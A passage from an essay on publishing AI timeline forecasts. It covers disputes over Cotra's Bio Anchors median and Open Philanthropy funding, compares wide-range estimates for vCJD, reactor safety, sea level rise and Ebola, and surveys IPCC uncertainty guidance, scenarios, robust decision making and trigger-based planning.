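Other people may have adopted the median, regardless of how the foundation used it. Yudkowsky suspects that researchers knew what their funder believed and adjusted their own views, or that the foundation selected people who already agreed. As an example, he said that a group of superforecasters paid by the foundation had given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

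A commenter found that the superforecasters had actually given it at least 5%, assuming Yudkowsky meant the 2022 tournament. The commenter added that their forecasts for spending on training runs were far below Cotra's, and that they should have predicted faster progress if they were trying to please Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky answered that the foundation secretly wanted people to disagree with it by arguing for later dates and lower risk. He said that all the money in a contest for changing its views had gone to arguments of that kind. The commenter replied that it was just as easy to imagine the foundation wanting more extreme forecasts to make its own look moderate. Yudkowsky's suspicion is hard to test if it can explain forecasts on either side of the foundation's own. He conceded that the superforecasters might simply have been bad at predicting AI.

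Shah accepts that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy but attributes this mainly to its reputation for good thinking. He compares it to the rationalist community's deference to Yudkowsky, who controls much less money, and thinks both groups underestimate how much they defer.

The forecasters' own histories, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, offer some evidence on this. In 2021, Lifland's views roughly matched the probabilities that Karnofsky had published, including the 50% chance by 2060. He explains that he generally assumed people working on AI safety were biased towards early dates. By early 2024 his median had moved to 2038, and he thought one reason might be that he had further digested a revision by Cotra. This looks like deference to people he respected, which kept his median late at first and perhaps later helped bring it forward.

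Kokotajlo used the same work to calculate a much earlier date. His median was around 2050 in early 2020, before Cotra released her draft. He changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. By November, he was giving even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. He recalls the model shifting his intuitions, though he admits that the cause is hard to identify. Yudkowsky objects that if the same method yields 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, the intuition probably came first. Either way, Kokotajlo could use the spreadsheet without accepting Cotra's median, and he went on to lead the most widely read forecast of an early date.

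### Records that could settle the funding dispute

Most of the evidence so far consists of recollections, and many of the people offering them had a stake in the answer. Shah's former centre received money from Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky directed the spending, and MIRI had hoped for larger grants. Several documents that came up in the discussion could help:

- In a 2016 post on its views about advanced AI, Karnofsky wrote that a chance of more than 10% within twenty years was important to how highly the foundation ranked AI risk. Shlegeris quotes this as evidence that early dates mattered. It predates Bio Anchors by four years, so it can't show what Cotra's median changed.
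- According to one commenter, a report on a grant to MIRI says the foundation could have chosen any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and picked the lowest because of the signal it would send. If so, reputation rather than timelines determined the size of that grant.
- The contest awards and judges' comments would show whether Yudkowsky has described the winners fairly. They would not show why the judges preferred them.

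Internal assessments of grant proposals from 2020 to 2022 would be more useful, especially for proposals the foundation turned down. Karnofsky's account would look strong if staff routinely asked what a project would be worth if AI arrived within ten years, and Yudkowsky's would if they rejected work because they thought AI was thirty years away.

The public list of grants is not enough to tell which projects the foundation funded. One commenter searched it for a forecasting project by Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, and concluded that the foundation probably hadn't paid for the project. Steinhardt replied that it had, apparently by paying the forecasting company directly. Even a complete archive would not contain the proposals that researchers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

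### Footnotes, definitions and unstated forecasts

Cotra's report also put an important caveat about its date in the footnotes. A commenter recalls that she mentioned there that advisers she highly respected expected transformative AI sooner. The caveat looks valuable now, but it hardly comes up in the argument about the thirty-year median.

Some readers have also overlooked how Cotra defined her milestone. Yudkowsky describes her estimate as a median for AGI, but she was forecasting an economic transformation, which could come years after AI that matches people at most tasks. One person in the discussion still considers a median around 2050 reasonable for that milestone. Cotra put the definition in the name, "transformative AI", but the term sounds interchangeable with "AGI" to anyone who hasn't compared the two.

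Yudkowsky says he probably wouldn't have objected if the foundation had labelled the estimate "Obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday". Few forecasters would accept that wording, but a label attached to the number itself might have reached more readers than a footnote. People can overlook labels too, as they did with the note beside Lifland's graphs.

This doesn't show how readers would have fared if Cotra or the AI Futures Project had published no date, but Yudkowsky's case offers a hint. He has avoided giving a median, so a commenter worked one out from his half-serious bet about 2030 and a December 2022 tweet suggesting that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. The commenter arrived at a median of 2028 to 2030 and judged it only very mildly ahead of Cotra's. Yudkowsky protested that he had told Cotra neither of them knew, though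 he had added that her dates were too late if he had to name a direction. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky had implied a date anyway through his choice of which forecasts to attack. The commenter could draw on years of Yudkowsky's public remarks, whereas readers of the carbon fibre report had only the report.

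## Wide-range estimates published or withheld in other fields

The carbon fibre commenter left no record of how readers used the flowchart, so it is hard to tell whether withholding the number was wise. Experts on disease, nuclear accidents and sea level rise have faced similar choices, and enough time has passed to compare their estimates with what happened.

### Deaths from mad cow disease in Britain

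Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Doctors first recognised it in Britain in 1996. By 2000 few people had fallen ill, but nobody knew how many were infected or how long the disease took to develop, so the early cases might have been most of the epidemic or only the start of it.

That August, a team led by the epidemiologist Azra Ghani published an estimate in *Nature* that put the death toll over the next 40 years between a few score and 136,000, according to Ingham (2003) of Agence France Presse. If "a few score" means about 60, the top of the range is about 2,300 times the bottom. The final estimate therefore spans about 3.4 orders of magnitude, similar to the spread in the carbon fibre market.

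Some news reports gave only the top of a range. In November 2000, Hyland (2000) wrote on the World Socialist Web Site, in *British government warns variant CJD deaths may rise to 250,000*, that the new worst case was double the previous estimate of 136,000. Epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine later argued for a few thousand deaths at most. Infection Control Today, in *New Study 'Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll*, wrote that their critics had put the toll "closer to 136,000", presenting the top of a range as an estimate.

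The London group's reasoning resembles converting FLOP to years in an AI timeline forecast. The cases so far were compatible with anything from a few hundred infections to several million. But if millions had been infected and so few were ill, the average incubation period had to be longer than a human life, so most of those infected would die of something else. The range of estimated deaths from the disease was therefore much narrower than the range of possible infections.

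By 2003 the vCJD epidemic was shrinking. Times Higher Education reports 28 deaths in 2000, 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, by Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, used these figures to narrow the range of projected deaths.

| Estimate | Deaths | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, over 40 years | A few score to 136,000 | About 2,300 |
| 2003, future deaths, from cases alone | 40 (9 to 540) | 60 |
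| 2003, future deaths, adding tests on stored appendices | 100 (10 to 2,600) | 260 |

*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* puts the British total at 178 cases as of 2024, and the last known patient died in 2016. About 122 people had died by the time of the 2003 estimates, so roughly 56 died afterwards, a number that falls between the two best guesses.

The actual count has so far stayed within the range from 2000, though the 40 years it covers aren't over. A single estimate from the middle of the range would have been far too high. The ordinary midpoint is about 68,000, some 380 times the actual count, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2,900, or 16 times the count. The team had good reason to publish only the ends of the range, though other people still chose the more frightening one.

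It is less clear that the range changed any major decision. Ingham mentions an "astronomical bill" for the BSE scare, but the government had already tightened its controls on beef, and those controls were justified across most of the range. Some uncertainty also remained despite the low death toll. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* cites a survey that found the abnormal protein in about one appendix in 2,000. In a population of 60 million, that would mean about 30,000 carriers, who might pass the disease on through blood or surgical instruments even if they never become ill.

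Researchers at Imperial College estimated how many people might die if BSE had also spread to sheep. *CJD from sheep could kill thousands*, an article on the farming website FWi, reported a range of 110 to 150,000 deaths. The lead researcher, Neil Ferguson, said the team had not tried to estimate how likely it was that sheep had BSE. FWi mentioned the assumption that BSE had spread to sheep in the article's first sentence but not in its headline.

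### The US Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how dangerous nuclear power plants were before it advised Congress on a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. No American commercial plant had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so the commission had to calculate the risk. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, was persuaded by the proposed method but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study".

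Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team drew event trees, which start from a failure such as a burst cooling pipe and branch according to whether each safety system then works. They used fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to broken parts and human mistakes, to estimate the chance that each system would fail. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that accident.

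The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the project, published the results in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Its executive summary gives the chance of a core melt as one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected by 1980. It puts the chance that those reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteor striking an American city. According to notes under the charts, the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

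The NRC said in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and its chairman praised the report as "soundly based". After members of Congress complained about the report's summary, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the report.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the error bounds were too narrow. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops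 both, such as a fire, both fail about one time in 1,000.

The reviewers also found that the executive summary was by far the most widely read part of the report, but that it described the report poorly and did not stress the uncertainty enough. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the report.

The NRC (1979) accepted the review's findings in January and withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. It no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but it kept the method and let its staff use the probabilities to compare designs. It also told staff to send the review to everyone known to have the study and to include it with every new copy. The NRC could do this because it controlled the distribution of its report, whereas Cotra could only ask readers not to separate her graphics from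 their caveats. But by then the summary had circulated for more than three years, and the NRC had to order a search of its own licensing decisions to find out how many had relied on the numbers.

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Even with all 100 reactors running, the study's rate implied less than a 2% chance of a core melt between its publication and that date. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply to Lewis, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If so, the true value was outside the published factor of five and the accident was even less likely than the study implied. One accident can't establish the true rate, but this one makes the reply's conclusion harder to accept.

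The study was more useful for identifying the main sources of risk than for estimating the total. It had identified small coolant leaks, routine disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error as important sources, and the reviewers complained that the NRC had not adjusted its research and regulation to match. All three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC had promoted the study's estimate of total risk, which was its least reliable result, and neglected its ranking of risks, which could be right even if the total was wrong. A compute-based forecast can likewise be useful for identifying the inputs that matter most, even if its median is badly wrong.

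### Sea level in the IPCC's 2007 report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its 2007 report projected that sea levels would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. Models could estimate how much seawater would expand as it warmed, but not how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea.

The IPCC assumed that the ice sheets would keep flowing at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003. According to its summary, quoted by the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007), the top of the range for sea-level rise would increase by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if the flow increased in step with temperature. The IPCC added that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that it knew too little to give an upper bound.

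So the highest figure in the range was not an upper limit on the forecast. It was also lower than the highest figure in the IPCC's previous report, which Grist gives as nearly 0.9 metres, so anyone who compared only the figures would have thought the danger had shrunk.

Many readers took the top of the range as an upper limit. *Popular press once again misconstrues results from scientific paper* (2008) criticizes headlines about a sea level rise of "up to 59 cm by 2100". Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist, told IEEE Spectrum that Bjørn Lomborg was using the same range to argue that sea level rise was no big deal. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) quotes O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer as writing that for many readers the caveat was "overshadowed by the numbers".

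Climate scientists disagreed about whether the IPCC was at fault. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had focused policymakers on expected outcomes at the expense of more extreme ones. A reply in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of their statements misleading and disputed that the IPCC had understated the risk by seeking consensus too early. The IPCC did publish the caveat, but it expressed it only in words, beside a numerical range.

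Caution may also have been easier for the scientists. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) thought his colleagues were too reticent about ice sheets, and he suspected that researchers who played down the dangers of climate change had had more success getting funding.

The missing part is hard to show on a chart. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* uses a lighter section at the top of the bar to allow for faster ice flow. That is an improvement, but a reader could easily mistake the top of the lighter section for the upper bound that the IPCC had declined to give.

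The published range can't be checked until the 2090s. Skeptical Science cites satellite measurements showing a rise of 3.2 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2011, against the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0. A century at 3.2 millimetres a year would add only 0.32 metres, so the sea could still end up within the range. Particular coastal defences are also hard to trace to the range, so the evidence that it did harm is mostly about what people believed.

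The carbon fibre analysts gave no market size, so nobody could mistake part of an estimate for the whole. The IPCC withheld one term and published the sum of the others, which readers could mistake for the full estimate. A forecaster makes the same mistake as the IPCC by publishing an earliest plausible date that omits a route to transformative AI that needs less compute, because nobody can estimate how likely it is. If the evidence supports only one end of a range, it is safer to publish that end alone, as in "at least 0.18 metres".

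### The CDC's projection of Ebola cases

In September 2014, Ebola was spreading quickly through Liberia and Sierra Leone, and governments were deciding how much help to send. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a spreadsheet to project the epidemic under different conditions (*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, 2014). They projected that the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody intervened further and people didn't change their behaviour. They thought the true number of cases was 2.5 times the reported number, so they put the total at 1.4 million.

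In the same report, the team also projected that the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December. They added that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" once the aid governments had already promised was in place.

The two large figures assume the same growth rate, so the gap between them doesn't reflect the greater uncertainty, which was how fast cases would grow. The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August, and cases were doubling about every 20 days. By a rough calculation, that gives about 400,000 cases by 20 January. (The CDC's figure is higher, probably because Liberia's cases were doubling faster.) Doubling every 15 days gives about 2.1 million, and doubling every 30 days gives about 78,000. Exponential growth magnifies errors in a forecast of the amount at a fixed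 date, but shrinks them in a forecast of when a fixed amount will be reached, such as Cotra's.

Meltzer and his co-authors acknowledged that three months might be a better limit for such projections, though theirs ran for nearly five. They had checked the model against new data for only 11 days ahead in Liberia and 16 in Sierra Leone, where its errors were below 9%.

Coverage of the estimate gave the number more prominence than its condition. The first sentence of Sheridan's *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015* (2014) calls the figure a worst case, but the headline contains no condition. *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014), a blog post from the next day, noted that the CDC's caveats generally appeared much further down the page than the number. The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) describes the estimates as "a warning and a call to action", so the agency had not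 intended the number as a neutral forecast either.

*Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues) reports that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the Ebola projections, and that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization thought the projections had "galvanized countries". Some of the aid had been promised beforehand, so the projections' full effect is unclear.

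By mid-January there were about 21,000 cases. The news agency AP, in *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*, calculated that the projection of 1.4 million was about 65 times too high. Martin Meltzer's defenders replied that his projection assumed no intervention, but the world did intervene. The CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) allows a closer check by comparing the uncorrected projections with reported cases for each country.

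| Country | Projected by 27 December 2014 without further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

Sierra Leone had more cases than the CDC had projected without intervention, even though help had arrived. In Liberia, weekly cases peaked in mid-September, about a week before the CDC published the projection. Earlier relief work and changes in behaviour may have caused the decline, but aid prompted by the projection can't have. The model also misjudged how the epidemic would grow, so the defence is only partly convincing.

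Aaron King, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told AP that people lose confidence in public health when dire predictions fail. Meltzer said he was not sorry, and defended giving a single figure with the story about President Johnson and the cattle, which Manski tells to criticise the practice. The CDC's January update was more careful. It projected 15,700 cases in Sierra Leone by 20 March if nothing changed, 13,500 if the isolation of patients improved slightly, and 20,100 if it worsened slightly.

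AI forecasts also have conditions of this kind. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 ranges assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as the technology allowed. If governments slow AI down, partly because of such forecasts, the forecasters can say that their condition failed. Unless they also publish a projection for slower development, nobody will be able to tell whether the original forecast was any good.

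### The IPCC's guidance on what to publish

In 2010 the IPCC gave its authors new instructions for reporting uncertainty. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) list six forms a statement can take, lettered A to F, and ask authors to use the most informative one the evidence supports.

| Form | What is known | What authors should publish |
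|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | The factors that govern it and the indicators to watch |
| B | Its direction | The direction, and why the opposite is unlikely |
| C | Its order of magnitude | The order of magnitude, with the assumptions behind it |
| D | A range | The range, what sets its ends and, where appropriate, the chance of a value outside it |
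| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | The probability, with attention to the extremes |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, including the tails |

Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve forms E and F for cases where confidence is high or very high. By that standard, the Reactor Safety Study should not have used form E, because its probabilities could support little more than comparisons between designs. The 2007 sea level projection used form D and gave no probability for values above its range because too little was known. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete or mistaken understanding of how something works. The ice sheets are one example, and the possibility that none of Cotra's anchors applies is another.

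The parts of a compute-based forecast support very different forms:

| Part of the forecast | What is known | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in raw training compute since 2020 | 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x | F |
| Compute that developers can afford over the next five years | Recent trends, and limits on chips and the length of training runs | D |
| Compute that they can afford in 2060 | More than today, by an unknown amount | B |
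| Future algorithmic progress | About 3x a year recently, but the rate can differ tenfold between tasks | C |
| Computing power of the brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | D |
| Computation needed for transformative AI | Competing hypotheses spread over about 22 orders of magnitude | A |
| Date of transformative AI | Depends on everything above except the first row | D, with low confidence |

These placements are debatable. The IPCC's scale treats a range as more informative than an order of magnitude, which is true of most climate projections. But the range for the brain is four orders of magnitude wide, so it is less informative than a reliable order of magnitude would be. The computation needed for transformative AI could also count as form D, because Cotra gave a range. Form A seems more accurate, since she had no measurements of the quantity and the hypotheses differ on what determines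 it. The lower end of the range is better supported, because past training runs rule out the lowest values.

If compute keeps growing fast, a range of twenty orders of magnitude in the compute requirement becomes a range of a few decades in the forecast date. That date range is usable even though the requirement is so uncertain, provided the true requirement is within the estimated range.

Cotra published the date in form F, as a full distribution with a median. Her warnings show that she lacked the high confidence the IPCC requires. A strict reading of the guidance would rule out both the median of 2052 and the 18% chance by 2036. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not", their term for a probability of 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. A median date implies even odds of arrival by then, so a forecaster who gives one without good evidence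 comes close to using even odds to express a lack of knowledge.

The guidance lets authors present low-confidence findings on matters of major concern if they explain why, and it lets them assess a condition separately from its consequence. For example, a forecaster could write that if effective compute keeps growing 10.7x a year and the gap in 2020 was twelve orders of magnitude, developers will be able to afford the training run by about 2032. The forecaster can have high confidence in the arithmetic and low confidence in the size of the gap. Given the Ebola projection, it would be wise to state these assumptions in the headline.

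The IPCC's rule may be too strict for a funder asking about 2036, who would still want a probability. The IPCC speaks for a whole field, with hundreds of authors and a large published literature, whereas Cotra was reporting her own judgement. Lewis and his colleagues were more permissive about nuclear risk, accepting subjective probabilities from people with enough technical expertise. They thought that even bounds on some inputs could give useful results if analysts stated them properly. Where the data were inadequate, they wanted analysts to describe the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond those bounds.

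The two approaches differ most on early dates. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution, with figures where possible, because unlikely outcomes can do the most damage. In Bio Anchors, the early tail depends partly on Cotra's admittedly arbitrary adjustment to the lifetime anchor. A forecaster who follows the IPCC could publish the reasons an early date is possible and what would make it more likely, but not its probability.

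## Scenarios, flowcharts and plans tied to triggers

The IPCC's guidance is that authors who can't support a probability should publish the factors that affect the outcome and the indicators to watch. Forecasters and planners can do this by describing possible futures without odds, stating the condition under which a forecast holds, testing a plan against many futures, or deciding in advance which events will prompt which actions. None of these methods requires a median year, but they tend to involve a judgement about likelihood or timing at a later step.

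### Scenarios without odds

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. In one, a rich world keeps burning fossil fuels and the concentration of carbon dioxide triples by 2100. In another, an egalitarian world moves to clean technology and a service economy. The authors declined to say which futures were more likely. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, recalls that at an IPCC meeting in Marrakech, almost all the authors defended calling the six main scenarios "equally sound".

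Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, thought scenarios without odds left out half of what governments needed, because risk is probability multiplied by consequence. A politician has to weigh global warming against housing, security and health research, and can't do that from a list of consequences alone. He gave the example of a strike by an asteroid ten kilometres wide, which would be an unimaginable catastrophe but is nobody's first priority to prevent because the odds are about one in 100 million a year. He warned that if scientists gave no odds, politicians would have to guess what the scientists thought.

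Nebojsa Nakicenovic, the scenarios' lead author, disagreed. *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, *Nature*, July 2001) argued for studying all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess the most likely one.

Two weeks later, two climate scientists supplied odds of their own. The IPCC had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, wanted to know how likely the ends of that range were. Since the scenarios came without probabilities, they treated all 35 that they used as equally likely. They combined these with 25 values for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and five values for each of three other uncertain quantities:

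35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 model runs

This gave a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C and a 0.6% chance of warming above 5.8°C. Wigley and Raper said that the assumption of equal likelihood needed further investigation.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they make the forecast depend on how many scenarios of each kind the forecasters happened to write. If three scenarios have AI arriving early and one has it arriving late, equal weighting gives a 75% chance of early arrival. Splitting the late scenario into three variants lowers that chance to 50% without any new evidence about AI.

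Schneider used to ask his audiences whether the egalitarian scenario was more likely than the fossil-fuel one. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen thought it was. A show of hands in front of a speaker with known views is poor evidence about future emissions, but it suggests that people rank scenarios by likelihood even when the authors refuse to.

So Schneider was probably right that readers supply their own probabilities when a report gives none. It is less clear that experts would supply better ones. IPCC (2007) summarises the case for experts, which is that they can use established techniques to control the biases in their judgement. On the other side, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, pointed out that emissions depend on societies and technologies that may change as much this century as they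 did in the last. They also expected decision-makers to believe whichever expert probabilities suited their existing values.

The dispute resumed in 2020, when Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked the IPCC to attach probabilities to its scenarios. They considered the scenario with very high emissions a highly unlikely worst case, and worried that people had been describing it as "business as usual". Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert replied in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) that a single set of probabilities would give decision-makers a false sense of certainty, but they agreed that the IPCC should tell readers the high scenario was not among the most likely.

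A label such as "faster than we expect" beside the title is a useful compromise for AI scenarios. An author who can't defend a percentage can often still rank one scenario against another, and the label would make readers less likely to mistake a scenario for a dated prediction, as many did with *AI 2027*.

### Forecasts that hold under a condition

AI timelines are uncertain partly because we don't know what governments and companies will choose to do. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to leave those choices out and forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that the dates allowed for political slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed they didn't, so two forecasters who agreed completely about the technology could still have given different dates.

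Readers who want an overall forecast have to put the politics back in. Under the new condition, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that governments slow development down, and a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by that date if they do. The reader's overall probability is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

A reader who thinks a slowdown is 70% likely gets 32%. Leaving that probability to readers is sensible, since the forecasters know more about software than about legislatures, but it depends on readers doing the calculation.

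The condition is also hard to check. Development never goes exactly as fast as it could, because export controls, planning rules for data centres and companies' own caution all slow it a little. It would be easier to score a forecast with a measurable condition, such as the compute in the largest training run growing at least 4x a year until 2029.

Sarma and colleagues want conditional forecasts to show how timelines change under different investment and diplomatic choices. They observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. The decision-maker may not learn this from an ordinary conditional forecast either. Legislators are most likely to restrict AI when it is advancing quickly, so forecasters might give an earlier date if a strict law passes by 2028 than if none does, even if they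 all believe the law would delay AI. To learn the law's effect, someone would have to ask the forecasters about the same circumstances with and without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, uses conditions to look for early signs. Its conditional trees start from a distant question and work back to nearer events that would change a forecaster's answer. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI an 18% chance by 2036, and considers two events that each have a 30% chance of happening by 2028. (The events and their probabilities are invented.)

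| Event by 2028 | Chance of AI by 2036 if it happens | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 40% | 8.6% |
| Second event | 20% | 17.1% |

The last column follows from the others, because the two branches have to average to 18%. A funder who needs at least a 10% chance to justify a programme should watch for the first event, since the programme is no longer worth funding if that event doesn't happen. The second event can't change the decision. A tree like this still needs odds on every branch, but people can check some of them in 2028 instead of 2036.

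### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes worked at RAND, a US research organisation that advises governments, and wanted planners to stop beginning with a prediction. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, replaced the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of futures. Their method, robust decision making, has four steps:

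1. Decision-makers list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and record how a proposed plan performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail.
4. They compare ways of fixing those failures, weigh what each would cost, and test the revised plan in the same way.

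A conventional analyst and a robust analyst might run the same cases but, as Lempert and colleagues explained in 2004, they report different things. The conventional analyst gives the probability of each outcome, while the robust analyst divides the cases into successes and failures and describes what the failures have in common.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Southern California water agency used the method. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 25-year plan, written in 2005, relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water and did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

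The plan failed in about 120 cases. RAND had varied six uncertain quantities, but high costs came from changes in three of them together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. The agency could therefore concentrate on that combination without agreeing on how likely it was.

RAND then tried an adaptive version with the same early investments. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take further action if the gap exceeded a set limit.

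| Plan | High-cost cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original 2005 plan | About 120 |
| Same plan, reviewed every five years | About 30 |
| Reviewed plan with more recycling and more water stored for dry years | 25 |

The agency chose the third plan. Nearly all the improvement came from the reviews, which cost little at the start. But these results come from RAND's model, in which the agency notices and responds to every gap, not from the region's actual water supply. Nor do 120 failures in 200 cases mean a 60% chance of failure, because the proportion depends on which cases the analysts included, as it did when Wigley and Raper counted scenarios.

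A second application was closer to deciding what to publish. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know if the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 11 September 2001. The other was how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners.

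The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay no compensation, and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. RAND published a chart showing which combinations of the two assumptions made the guarantee save money. It saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Members of Congress could see that the guarantee would fail to save money only if future Congresses paid little or no compensation, and they renewed it.

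An AI forecaster could publish the same kind of boundary, such as "this programme is worth its cost if you give transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036". Readers then only have to decide whether their own probability is above or below 10%. For someone whose probability is near 10%, that may be as hard as making the forecast.

A more basic difficulty with using robust decision making for AI is that the method needs a model to generate its futures. The water agency had a good model of how rainfall affects shortages, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI capabilities lead to economic growth or catastrophe. The ranges fed into the model can also be too narrow, as a range built from Cotra's sources on algorithmic progress would have been.

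Lempert and Nakicenovic acknowledged in 2004 that their approach depends on analysts' choices of models, ranges and strategies, and is in many respects more subjective than prediction. They recommended ordinary prediction where science can set firm limits on a problem or where decision-makers have few ways to hedge.

### Changing course at a signal

The five-yearly water review is a simple trigger. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller method for building plans around triggers, developed for water management in the Rhine delta.

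The planners first list possible actions and ask under what conditions each would stop meeting its objectives, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its adaptation tipping point. They run many scenarios to estimate when each action would reach that point, its "sell-by date". They then draw a map, like a metro map, showing which actions can follow which.

In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and the planners have four possible replacements. Actions A and D would work for the next 100 years in every scenario. Action B would last only about five years. Action C would last 100 years in all scenarios but one. Planners who choose C don't need to know today how probable that scenario is, as long as they can recognise it in time to switch to another action.

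Planners choose signposts, which are information to track, and triggers, which are values at which a prepared action begins. When a trigger is reached, they might protect the existing plan, correct it, or try to exploit an unexpected opportunity. If the plan's main assumptions have failed, they reassess the whole plan.

Haasnoot and colleagues write that the exact date of a tipping point is unimportant as long as it is "roughly right". Their example is a tipping point expected in about 50 years, with 40 the earliest and 60 the latest. Forecasts of transformative AI are much less precise. In 2020, a planner with a ten-year project would have had to start almost immediately to be ready by Cotra's 10% date, but could have waited 70 years to start and still been ready by her 80% date.

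Lawrence and colleagues also say that planners must know lead times. Coastal flood defences take a long time to plan and build and may then stand for more than 50 years, so a government can't wait until the sea reaches the top of the old wall before planning a new one.

It is difficult to prove that such plans work better than plans based on a prediction. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier author's view that following a single plan can't establish this without a competing plan for comparison. The carbon fibre flowchart was not compared with an alternative either, so even a full record of how readers used it would not have shown whether it worked better.

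### RAND's advice on AI

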